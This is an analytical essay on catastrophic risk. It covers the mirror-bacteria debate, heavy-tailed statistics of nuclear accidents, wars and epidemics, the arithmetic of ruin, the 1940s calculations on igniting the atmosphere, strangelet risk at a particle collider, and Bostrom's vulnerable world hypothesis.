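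Some scientists find this too gloomy. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, told the same magazine that mirror bacteria would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts that they would evade immune systems. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), he points to animal studies in which short mirror proteins provoked strong immune responses. He also argues that several common antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, that chemists could make mirror versions of others, and that drug-resistant germs are probably the greater threat.

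The little evidence so far on antibiotics goes against Perrin. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) describes preliminary computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, which suggest that few existing drugs would be effective. Even excellent drugs would protect only the patients who received them, and would do little for forests, insects or wild animals. This dispute therefore matters less to the worst case than the disputes about immunity and survival in the wild.

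Those two questions remain open. In September 2025 the National Academies held a workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that grew out of the warning. The proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), record individual opinions and no consensus. One participant said that much of the evidence needed to judge the threat is missing. Others asked whether mirror organisms could find enough food, whether natural predators might eat them after all and how quickly an immune system would respond to repeated exposure. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is offering grants to study some of these questions safely with separate mirror molecules, but no safe experiment could show how a living mirror bacterium would fare in the wild.

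Mirror biology is a partial exception to the premise that benefit and harm draw on the same capabilities. Sebastian Oehm, another of the 38, told BBC Science Focus that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are the reverse. Medicines made from mirror molecules might last longer because the body is slow to break them down. A ban on mirror bacteria would therefore give up little of value. But progress with the molecules also makes the bacteria easier to build, and researchers disagree about how complex a mirror component anyone should be allowed to make. Oehm wants the limit set well short of a living cell, so that exceeding it slightly would not put the world at risk.

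Members of the group that warned about mirror bacteria wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating them had stopped. Several American funders have refused to support such work. Signatories of a statement at a 2025 biotechnology conference opposed creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks, and Ireland reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible.

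These are mostly recommendations and voluntary decisions. In February 2026 Ireland saw no sign of a formal moratorium. This disappointed Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who considers a promise not to directly pursue mirror life an uncontroversial first step. Others worry about stopping valuable work. In *How to Safely Study "Mirror Life"* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025), the sociologist John Evans and four colleagues instead propose a series of decision points at which scientists would review the risks before going further.

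In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue for acting early because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They expect few reliable warning signs before then. They want the United States to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. They also want it to work openly with China, because they consider secrecy unworkable and destabilising, and because cooperating only with allies could push rivals into competing.

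Experts usually estimate that mirror life is 10 to 30 years from being created. In November 2026, British researchers proposed detecting it by attaching fluorescent dyes to its molecules and measuring the twist of the light the dyes give off. They have not tested the method yet, though they could begin with ordinary cells (Nield, 2026, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*). A working detector might give some places time to protect themselves, but if Kalra and colleagues are right, it could not bring mirror bacteria back under control.

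## What the record of accidents, wars and epidemics shows

Mirror bacteria do not exist, and nobody has fought a war with thousands of nuclear weapons, so estimates of their effects come from models. Accidents, wars and epidemics have happened hundreds of times, and researchers have compiled long lists of them. If technology makes rare events more extreme, one might expect the worst events on these lists to become more severe over time. Better reporting, politics or luck can also produce that trend, so the trend alone would not show that technology caused it.

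### Nuclear accidents

Nuclear power is so recent that a list of its accidents can cover the technology's whole history. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, a 2015 preprint by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, lists 174 accidents between 1946 and 2014. It counts any unintended event at a nuclear plant, a uranium mine or another part of the fuel cycle that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. It estimates each accident's cost, including destroyed property, emergency work, clean-up, evacuation, fines and legal claims, and adds $6 million for each death. Most of the analysis uses only accidents that cost at least $20 million, since smaller ones often go unreported.

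The number of nuclear accidents per reactor fell from the 1970s, dropped sharply after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 and then levelled off at a rate that amounts to about one accident a year worldwide.

The distribution of nuclear accident costs changed around 1980, soon after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the tail went from thin to extremely heavy, with the later costs following a Pareto distribution with an index of about 0.55. The Fukushima accident of 2011 cost $166 billion, nearly 60 percent of the total for all 174 accidents.

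The journal version, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017), uses more accidents and very different cost estimates for some of them. The estimate for Chernobyl rose from $32 billion to $259 billion and the one for Three Mile Island from $2.8 billion to $11 billion, according to the list in Hakner (2016), *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say*. By the new estimates, Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost about five times as much as all the other accidents combined. The fall in the median and the index of the tail are about the same as in the preprint, but the forecast changed more. The preprint gave an even chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, and the journal version changes this to within 60 to 150 years.

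The most likely explanation for the change around 1980 is that reforms prevented many moderate accidents but few extreme ones. After Three Mile Island, operators trained on full simulators of their own control rooms and received new emergency instructions. If a reform prevents half of 90 moderate accidents and none of 10 extreme ones, the extreme share rises from 10 to 18 percent, so the tail looks heavier even though the number of extreme accidents is the same. Operators may also have started to report more small accidents, which would lower the median even if safety had not improved.

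In *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), the same three researchers go further and write that past reforms "apparently spawned" the extreme accidents. The evidence for this is thin. The three costliest accidents in the preprint (Fukushima, Chernobyl and one at Tsuruga in Japan in 1995) all happened after 1980, but so did 59 of the 103 accidents in the comparison. If an accident's cost were unrelated to its date, the three costliest would all fall after 1980 about 18 percent of the time.

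When accidents are measured by radiation instead of cost, the extremes began before the reforms. Four accidents released far more radiation than the pattern among smaller accidents would predict. Wheatley and colleagues call such events "dragon kings", meaning extremes that seem to have their own mechanism, such as a failure that runs out of control. Two of the four, Three Mile Island itself and a 1957 accident at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union, came before the reforms.

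The reforms did not raise the upper limit on the damage a reactor can do. Reactors did grow larger over the decades, which may have raised it somewhat, but the preprint leaves comparisons between designs to later research. It also finds no sign in the data of a largest possible accident. Since the index is below 1, the average cost depends heavily on where that limit lies. The average is about $1.5 billion per accident if nothing worse than Fukushima can happen, $5.4 billion if an accident can cost ten times as much as Fukushima, and $20 billion if it can cost a hundred times as much.

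Ayoub and Sornette (2022), in *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power*, again found a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, this time for the severity of events that could have led to accidents. The largest events followed a separate pattern. They attribute 95 percent of the risk to causes outside the plant, and calculate that designs addressing those causes could reduce accidents on the scale of Fukushima to about one every 300 years across the world's reactors.

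### What the cost of an accident measures

Researchers can use dollar costs to compare a leak with a meltdown, but these costs depend on people's choices as well as on physical damage. On the radiation scale used in the preprint, Three Mile Island released more than Fukushima, yet it cost about a sixtieth as much.

Estimates for a single accident can also differ enormously. Nuclear Engineering International's *What is the cost of a reactor accident?* (2000) reported that studies from the early 1990s disagreed by several orders of magnitude about the costs that nuclear power imposes on society. In *Assessing the risks of nuclear accidents*, the French economists Bizet and Lévêque trace such gaps to three choices: which losses to include, whether to rely on past accidents or engineers' scenarios, and how to price things like health. They also doubt that probabilities can be estimated from the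 accident record. That record covered about 14,500 reactor-years and included 12 core meltdowns, some of them very limited, at reactors that differed in design, location and regulation.

Fukushima dominates a list of disasters ranked by cost, but it would rank very low in a list by deaths, even counting those from the evacuation and expected cancers. *What are the effects of nuclear accidents?* (2021), published by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, puts the toll so far at 46 for Chernobyl and none for Fukushima. That count excludes people who died because of the response. Wheatley and colleagues cite at least 573 deaths from the Fukushima evacuation and expect hundreds more from cancer.

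Taleb calls an unexpected event with an extreme impact a "black swan". In *The curse of the Black Swan*, the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart (2016) argue that the impact usually comes from how people react, and that the reaction is often out of proportion to the event. The tsunami that struck Japan in 2011 killed nearly 20,000 people, but the nuclear accident it set off provoked a more extreme response. In 1985 a bomb destroyed an Air India airliner that had left Canada, killing 329 people, 280 of them Canadians. Relative to population, Canada lost about as many people as the United States did on 11 September 2001. Canada responded by tightening airport security and opening a police investigation, while the United States invaded Afghanistan.

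They also accuse Taleb of selection bias. If a black swan must by definition have an extreme impact, every black swan will seem to have changed the world, and shocking events that changed little are left out of the comparison. Many of the most important changes of the past few centuries, such as the spread of democracy and better health, came about gradually. This is a fair warning against judging an event's physical size by its consequences. It matters less for the largest disasters, because a war that killed a third of humanity would be consequential however calmly the survivors reacted.

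### Wars between states

Deaths in war have a longer record. In the 1940s, the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson claimed that wars begin at random, at a constant average rate, and that their death tolls follow a power law. Clauset tested both claims on the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and could reject neither, although the power law holds only for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths.

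The "long peace" since the Second World War is the main challenge to this picture. Clauset calls a war large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the deadliest quarter. Ten such wars began between 1914 and 1939, or one every 2.7 years, but only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

To test whether luck could explain the difference, Clauset kept the real starting dates and gave each war a size picked at random from the 95 real sizes, then repeated this many times. Of the simulated histories, 62 percent contained a period at least as long and as quiet as the long peace, and 11 percent contained a period as violent as 1914 to 1939. The long peace would have to continue for about a century after 2003 before luck became an implausible explanation. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 began another large war by this definition.

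The same model gives a 43 percent chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War. Simple counting gives 42 percent. One of the 95 wars was that deadly, and about 52 wars begin per century at the historical rate, so the chance of at least one such war is 1 − (94/95)^52. The model's estimate therefore depends largely on a single war.

The number of battle deaths per war shows no detectable trend between 1823 and 2003, even though the world's population grew about sixfold and armies went from muskets to missiles. Clauset calls this "a profound mystery". It may be a coincidence, with wars becoming rarer in Europe while they became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia.

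But the test has little power to detect a change, because few of the 95 wars were large. It also cannot detect a higher upper limit, because Clauset's main simulation draws only from the sizes of past wars and so never produces one deadlier than the Second World War. Battle deaths also leave out most of the people modern weapons can kill. The data give 16.6 million battle deaths for the Second World War, but estimates that include civilians range from 48 million to 85 million. In a nuclear war, civilians would probably make up a far larger share of the dead.

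### How a war becomes large

A war can become large because it is intense from the start, lasts a long time or escalates. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, compared these explanations using yearly battle deaths in civil and interstate wars from 1946 to 2008. They divided each year's deaths by those of the year before, so a result of 3 means that deaths tripled.

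The length of a war explains little about how many people it kills. A rebellion in Ethiopia had lasted 25 years by 2008 and killed about 650 people, while the last four years of the Chinese civil war killed more than a million. Escalation explains much more because it multiplies the rate of killing. A war that kills 1,000 people in its first year and continues at that rate will have killed 5,000 after five years. If deaths triple every year, it will have killed 121,000. Models without escalation could not produce wars as large as the real ones.

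A war's deadliness can change tenfold or even hundredfold from one year to the next, and increases are about as common as decreases. Very deadly civil wars tend to become less deadly, which limits their size. Wars between states show no such tendency, but this finding is less certain because only 18 lasted long enough to measure year-to-year changes.

These results suggest that the size of most wars depends more on whether both sides keep escalating than on how destructive their weapons were at the outset. Weapons may still determine how far escalation can go. No war in the data became nuclear, so the data cannot show how large a war could now become.

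### Ancient wars that killed a large share of humanity

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years, each with more than 3,000 casualties. The table shows four of them and the share of the world's population each killed, calculated from the paper's middle estimates.

| Conflict | Deaths, middle estimate (range) | World population | Share killed | Share killed per year |
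|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Kingdoms, China, 220–280 | 38 million (36–40 million) | 202 million | 19% | 0.3% |
| An Lushan rebellion, China, 755–763 | 13 million (8–36 million) | 240 million | 5% | 0.7% |
| First World War, 1914–1918 | 15 million (15–18 million) | 1.8 billion | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Second World War, 1939–1945 | 73 million (48–85 million) | 2.3 billion | 3% | 0.5% |

On these figures, two wars fought with swords and bows each killed a larger share of the world's population than any war fought with tanks and bombers. By that measure, the worst recorded wars have not become more severe.

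Bad data may be part of the explanation. Historians long inferred the toll of the An Lushan rebellion from a drop in the number of people on Chinese tax registers, but the rebellion may also have left fewer tax collectors to count them. Cirillo and Taleb think the true toll could be a tenth of the usual figure, or about 0.5 percent of humanity. Historians also tend to group many separate ancient conflicts under one name. The Three Kingdoms period, for example, lasted 60 years, ten times as long as the Second World War, and killed a smaller share of humanity per year. But grouping doesn't explain the An Lushan rebellion, which lasted only eight years and, on the middle estimate, still killed a larger share of humanity per year than the Second World War.

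The ancient wars in China killed a large share of humanity, despite their short reach, because a large share of humanity lived there. A toll of 38 million would be more than half of Han China's peak population, but people in Rome, India and Mexico carried on as before. A war can therefore kill a large share of humanity and still leave most of the world untouched. The older wars show that killing a tenth of humanity doesn't require modern technology, but they don't show that any ancient army could have reached everyone.

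Cirillo and Taleb's own analysis deals with a different problem, which is how to estimate the average toll of a war when the tail is very heavy but the world's population caps it. They transform each death toll Y with the formula

φ(Y) = L − H × log((H − Y)/(H − L))

where L is the smallest toll counted and H is the world's population, 7.2 billion in 2015. The formula barely changes ordinary wars. It turns a toll of 72 million into about 72.4 million. But a toll of 3.6 billion becomes about 5 billion, and as the toll approaches the whole population the transformed number grows without limit. Cirillo and Taleb can then apply the standard mathematics of heavy tails to the transformed numbers, and convert the results back to obtain a finite average. That average is at least one and a half times the average of the recorded wars, so the record makes war look less deadly than it probably is. They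 also found no trend in how often large wars began over the past 500 years. Their results changed little when they left out part of the data or picked death tolls at random from the range of historians' estimates.

Before applying the formula, the analysis scales every war's death toll up to today's population and gives all the wars the same maximum toll. This assumes that a war in the third century could in principle have killed everyone. That is reasonable for estimating an average, but it means the analysis cannot test whether technology has raised the maximum.

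### Pinker's case for declining violence

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that most kinds of violence have declined over the centuries, partly because of trade and stronger states. He measures the severity of a war by the share of the population it kills, a natural choice for estimating a person's risk of dying violently.

The evidence for a decline in large wars depends on how their size is measured. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, studied 570 wars from 1816 to 2007, including civil wars, and tested each possible turning point in a wide range of years to see whether a smaller proportion of the later wars were large. With raw battle deaths, the estimated probability of a decline never rises above 37 percent. With deaths divided by world population, it passes 66 percent in 1940 and stays above that level,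 and the most likely turning point is 1947.

Some of that difference comes from dividing by a larger population. If the population grows sixfold and wars kill as many people as before, the share killed per war falls by five-sixths, even if people are no more peaceful. Clauset objects that dividing by world population assumes everyone on Earth is equally likely to contribute to any war, which would mean that doubling Canada's population makes a war in Yemen deadlier. Cirillo and Taleb quote a critic who asks whether Pinker would be satisfied with two million war deaths a year once the population reaches nine billion.

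The objection is sound about what causes wars, but the share of the population killed is still the right measure of how close a war comes to killing everyone. By that measure, Pinker probably has the stronger case for the past two centuries. Wars have not grown along with the population, and van Weezel notes that raw death counts show no sign of worsening either. Research on democracy, alliances and trade also supports Pinker, since all three seem to make war less likely.

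None of this is evidence about the upper limit, which can rise while the average risk of dying in war falls. Clauset adds that whatever promotes peace can be reversed, since alliances can break up and democracies can become autocracies.

### Four centuries of epidemics

Epidemics are a better test than wars of whether greater reach has made events worse, because trade and travel help to spread them. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) assembled records of 476 epidemics since 1600 and measured the intensity of each, meaning deaths per year as a share of the world's population. The influenza of 1918 to 1920 killed an estimated 32 million people, or about 5.7 of every thousand people in the world per year.

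Above a low threshold, the intensities of epidemics fit a curve with a Pareto-like tail and an index of about 0.71. With that index, an epidemic twice as intense is about 61 percent as likely, and one ten times as intense is about a fifth as likely. The number of epidemics varied over time by a factor of nine, far more than the curve seemed to vary. Marani and colleagues therefore let the frequency change from period to period and kept the intensity curve fixed.

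By this method, the world around 1918 could expect an epidemic at least as intense as the 1918 influenza about once every 91 years. Today it could expect one about once every 400 years. The chance per century has fallen from 67 percent to 22 percent, entirely because fewer epidemics were recorded between 2000 and 2019. If new diseases emerged three times as often, which Marani and colleagues consider possible within decades because of environmental change, the interval would shrink to 127 years.

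The figure of 400 years combines a recent frequency of epidemics with an intensity curve based only on epidemics between 1600 and 1945. Marani and colleagues left out later ones because vaccines and drugs had begun to cut epidemics short. They also excluded diseases that were still active, including HIV and Covid-19. These choices are sensible for studying untreated epidemics, but they remove nearly all the evidence that could show whether modern technology has changed how severe epidemics are. Cheap air travel, which helps epidemics spread, and mass vaccination against most diseases, which limits them, both came after 1945.

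The study therefore gives no evidence on whether epidemics have become more intense. It assumes that the curve stays the same. The good fit across many diseases and several centuries makes this assumption plausible for the period before 1945, but is little evidence for the period since.

Marani and colleagues put the intensity of Covid-19 at 0.33 deaths per thousand people per year, which under their model would occur about once every 59 years. They suggest that without lockdowns and other precautions the intensity might have been eight times as high, a level that would occur about once every 209 years. The recorded size of a modern epidemic therefore depends heavily on the response, and death records alone cannot distinguish a mild disease from a dangerous one that people contained.

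### Why no technology has yet caused such a catastrophe

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt, who studies AI, used the historical record to object to fears about technology. He searched Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour for events that killed at least 1 percent of humanity within a decade. He found eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven of these 17 events have happened since 1500, or about one every 50 years. An event's probability falls roughly in proportion to the share of humanity it kills, so an event that kills 10 percent should happen about once every 500 years. On that basis, the chance of one in the next 25 years is about 5 percent.

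Steinhardt points out that people have invented a great many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe of this size. A new technology alone is therefore little reason to expect a rate far from the historical one. He also considers the idea that the number of catastrophes depends on how much the economy grows rather than how many years pass. The world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did in the previous 1,900 years, so on this view catastrophes should now be far more common in each decade. The data so far do not fit this pattern. Nine famines in the first half of the 20th century killed at least 0.1 percent of humanity, but only one in the second half did. The number of major wars on that scale fell from five to one.

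This is good evidence against the claim that technology in general makes catastrophes more frequent, but weaker evidence about the worst that technology can do. One difficulty is that Steinhardt sorts events by type, and a technology can contribute to a catastrophe without having its own category. The Second World War counts as a war, although it depended on tanks, bombers and railways. Many catastrophes also have several causes, as with the epidemics that ships carried to the Americas.

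The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose that one major technology in a thousand causes a catastrophe, and that people have invented a thousand. The chance that none of them has caused one is 37 percent, so a clean record would not be very surprising. The chance that at least one of the next thousand will cause one is 63 percent. If the limit on how large a disaster can be has risen only recently, past records cannot reveal the new limit.

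Steinhardt accepts much of this. He writes that nuclear weapons make the worst possible war worse, and he advises looking for technologies that share features with past causes of catastrophe. Pathogens and invasive species copy themselves, armies coordinate large numbers of people, and changes in climate act on a large scale from the start. An engineered pathogen would also copy itself, which makes it more worrying than a new kind of engine.

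His rule also gives some evidence about the limit in the past. If the probability kept falling in proportion to the share killed, up to 100 percent, an event that killed everyone would happen about once every 5,000 years. Humanity's survival for 200,000 years would be almost impossible at that rate. The rate since 1500 may be too high for prehistory, when people lived further apart, but even a rate ten times lower would give humanity only a 2 percent chance of lasting so long. The probability must therefore have fallen much faster than the rule implies somewhere above the size of the largest recorded catastrophes.

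The records thus support heavy tails for accidents, wars and epidemics, and they are consistent with some limit having kept past disasters far from killing everyone. They do not show that technology has made the worst of these events larger. Any argument that the limit has since risen must rely on the physics of bombs and smoke and the biology of pathogens.

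## Catastrophes that spare no one and bring no benefit

A pure catastrophe would harm everyone, with no benefit to offset the harm and no unharmed part of humanity left to help, rebuild or learn. "Pure catastrophe" is a label of convenience, since the literature has no standard name for such an outcome. Even the deadliest wars and epidemics on record do not qualify, because they left some people better off and some regions untouched.

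Both conditions need a threshold. Nearly every disaster enriches someone, such as coffin makers, so a benefit counts as offsetting only if it makes up for a substantial part of the harm. A region counts as unharmed if it can still feed and govern itself and has resources left to help others.

### Four cases

The Black Death was not a pure catastrophe. It killed so many workers that survivors in England and other parts of western Europe could demand higher wages, or leave a lord who refused to pay them. It also never reached the Americas.

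A large nuclear war would come closer to sparing no one, because nuclear winter could starve people in countries that took no part. But in the worst case that researchers have modelled, more than a billion people survive, and some food exporters in the southern hemisphere might still feed themselves. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein feared that radiation from such a war could kill everyone. Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, thinks there would not be enough radiation for that, but does not rule out extinction through cold and famine.

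Human extinction would leave no people to benefit from it. Some animals might be better off without us, so whether it would bring no benefit at all depends on whose interests count. A disaster such as mirror bacteria is a clearer case, because it might also kill much of the rest of life.

A permanent worldwide tyranny is a borderline case. The rulers benefit and remain unharmed, but their gain is tiny compared with what everyone else loses, and they are the people least likely to help the victims.

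Pure and existential catastrophes overlap but are not the same. A famine that struck every country for five years and then ended would be pure, but humanity could recover from it. A disaster that permanently ended scientific progress might be existential even if some survivors lived comfortably.

A technology with many benefits can still cause a catastrophe that benefits no one. Baum's example is a plan to slow global warming by spraying particles into the stratosphere to block some sunlight. The particles fall out within about five to ten years, so people would have to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise rapidly while the survivors were still struggling with the first disaster. Baum thinks this "double catastrophe" could even cause human extinction, which any earlier decades of cooler summers would not make up for.

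### Why reaching everyone changes the problem

Recovery from a disaster usually depends on help from people it did not hit. After the Second World War, the United States, whose cities had not been bombed, sent western Europe about $13 billion in aid. A disaster that ruined every country would leave no such donor.

People also learn from disasters, as nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island. Bostrom argues that this trial-and-error approach cannot work for existential risks because there is no chance to do better next time. People would have to foresee the danger and pay for precautions before anyone could prove they were necessary. He doubts that existing institutions are suited to this, since they grew out of long experience with hazards that strike repeatedly. Countries also have a reason to let others pay, because reducing the risk protects everyone, including those who paid nothing.

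Bostrom acknowledges that people can learn something from milder versions of a disaster. Small asteroid impacts, for example, help astronomers estimate the odds of a large one. But he finds no precedent for most of the serious risks, and a disaster caused by a new technology may have no milder version to learn from.

Total loss also prevents people from offsetting losses with gains. Suppose a bet multiplies the stake by 1.5 in 99 cases out of 100 and wipes it out in the other. If 100 people each play once with their own money, about 99 of them win and can support the loser. If one player instead stakes everything 500 times in a row, the average result is enormous, because the stake grows by an average of 48.5 percent a round, but the player has a 99.3 percent chance of ending with nothing. Humanity is like the single player whenever it risks its own extinction.

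### The arithmetic of ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, build a rule for policy on this kind of bet. They call a loss "ruin" if nobody can recover from it, like that of a gambler who has lost everything and cannot return to the table. If each year carries a probability p of ruin, independent of other years, the chance of ruin within n years is

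1 − (1 − p)^n

With a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, the chance of ruin within 1,000 years is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. With a smaller yearly risk, the chance still reaches that level, but takes longer to do so.

| Period | Yearly risk of 0.1% | Yearly risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 years | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 years | more than 99.99% | 63% |

Taleb and colleagues conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. This goes too far for a risk that people take only once, since a one-in-10,000 risk taken once has only a one-in-10,000 chance of causing ruin. They answer that whatever made the first gamble look reasonable will do the same for the next. The formula also assumes that the yearly risk never falls. If it fell fast enough, humanity could survive indefinitely.

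They also argue that destroying everything is much more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it, because it removes the whole future. They treat the harm as infinite, so no finite benefit can justify any chance of it. But if every chance of ruin is infinitely bad, the rule cannot rank two options that both risk ruin. Refusing a technology may also risk ruin, for instance if that technology could have deflected an asteroid.

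Taleb and colleagues apply the rule only to harm that can spread through the whole world, because otherwise it would forbid everything. A mistake in crossing a road can kill the person who makes it, but it does not spread to other pedestrians. Taleb and colleagues exempt small-scale nuclear power because its accidents stay local, but they want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants and which a large share of humanity eats.

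Genetically modified crops are a poor example of a technology that could cause such a catastrophe. The US National Academies reviewed the research in 2016 and found no evidence that these crops are riskier to eat than others. Taleb and colleagues answer such arguments by saying that surviving several rounds of Russian roulette does not make the game safe. That is true, but they do not describe how a modified crop would kill everyone. They show that its effects could spread widely, but this does not show that the effects could be severe.

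### Whether a nuclear test could ignite the atmosphere

The builders of the first atomic bomb had to consider whether it might kill everyone. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the fear that an atomic explosion might set off nuclear fusion in the air, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). Nitrogen makes up most of the air, and at a high enough temperature its nuclei collide hard enough to fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough for its nitrogen to fuse too, the reaction would spread around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, took the worry to Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. In Compton's account, retold in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, they also discussed whether the hydrogen in the oceans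 might ignite.

The reaction could spread only if freshly heated air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which take heat from the nuclei and emit it as radiation that the surrounding air is too transparent to trap. Emil Konopinski, Teller and a third physicist compared the gains and losses in a report of August 1946. Where they did not know a quantity, they chose a value that made the reaction more likely to spread. For example, they assumed that fast nitrogen nuclei react every time they collide.

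Even so, the energy losses "always overcompensate the gains", according to the report quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin was narrowest above 100 billion degrees, where the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains. None of the bombs then planned could have heated enough air to that temperature, and in a larger fireball another process would have drained the energy even faster.

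The report nevertheless ended with a call for further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The scientists wrote this a year after the Trinity test, although Baum takes it as a sign that they hesitated beforehand. The wartime calculations probably followed similar reasoning, and Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, concluded from them that the danger was negligible.

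Physicists could not have used a small trial to find out whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. A bomb needs a minimum amount of plutonium or uranium to explode at all, and ordinary explosives do not get nearly hot enough. Physicists could measure in a laboratory how readily nitrogen nuclei react, but the first bomb test was also the first experiment to heat the open air that much. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, watched it from a distance. The flash lasted so much longer than he expected that for an instant he thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

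In an interview published in 1959, Compton reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in the 1946 report from which to derive such a figure. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up and that it was "far, far too large".

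Bostrom compares this calculation with the mistaken one for the Castle Bravo test. If the atmosphere had been able to burn, and this had been as easy to overlook as the extra energy from the lithium, life on Earth would have ended in 1945. In fact, the air could not have sustained the reaction, so a mistake in the ignition calculation would have done no harm. But the scientists had no safe way to find out whether their calculation was wrong.

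### How small a risk of total loss should be

Baum uses the term "great downside dilemma" for a choice in which success would greatly improve human life and failure could end civilisation. He compares it to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but someone too poor to pay for treatment of a serious illness might accept. The acceptable risk therefore depends partly on how bad life would be without the gamble. By the time of the Trinity test, Germany had surrendered and Japan was close to defeat, so the case for taking a desperate risk was weaker than in 1942.

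Rivalry can make such a gamble look necessary even when everyone would prefer to wait. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had left a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study could have settled the question. The project's leaders would have wanted the delay, but might have gone ahead because they feared Hitler would not wait.

Whether Compton's threshold is acceptable depends largely on whether future people count. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. The Second World War killed that many people every five hours, on average. By this measure, a test that shortened the war by a day would have been worth the risk. But Kent estimates that destroying the Earth would prevent 10^17 future lives, assuming 10 billion people at a time could live on it for another billion years. If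 those lives count, the same risk amounts to an expected loss of 300 billion lives.

Kent was responding to a dispute about a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State. Some people feared it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert all the matter it touched until it had consumed the Earth. One group of physicists reasoned that if such a disaster were likely, cosmic rays would already have made strangelets and destroyed stars. They calculated that the risk over the collider's ten-year life was at most 2 in 100 million, and wrote that it would be safe to run for 500 million years. But if the risk were at that limit, running the collider for that long would have a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth.

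For the planned ten years, that limit multiplied by the 6 billion people then alive gives 120 expected deaths. Kent argues that no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public. The true risk may well have been zero, since the physicists had calculated only an upper limit and had strong theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets do not exist. Kent objects that they and others presented the limit as reassuring in itself.

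To find a better standard, Kent started from British rules for radioactive waste, which cap the yearly risk of an accident that would kill about five people at one in a million. A disaster that killed 6 billion people would be about a billion times as deadly, so a consistent rule would require a yearly risk well below 10^−15. Counting future lives lowers the limit to 10^−22.

These limits are very strict. Kent discusses the rival view that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risks people already face. An asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. The physicists' upper bound on the collider's yearly risk is a fifth of the yearly risk of such an impact, so the collider passes this test. But that bound is about two million times higher than Kent's looser standard.

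It is also doubtful that anyone could show a risk is as low as 10^−15, because the chance of an undetected mistake in the safety argument is far larger. The standard might therefore forbid any experiment for which somebody could imagine a route to disaster. Kent is not convinced that it would stop much worthwhile activity, and says people should reconsider the policy if it did. More practically, he proposes that people agree on an acceptable risk before an experiment, and that experts with no stake in the experiment study the danger well in advance. He suggests that more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could have greatly lowered the upper limit on the collider's risk.

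### The urn of inventions

Bostrom applies similar reasoning to technology as a whole, comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. If the urn contains a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, people will eventually take it out if they keep drawing. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from breaking the law, no world authority can solve problems that need global cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation if they could.

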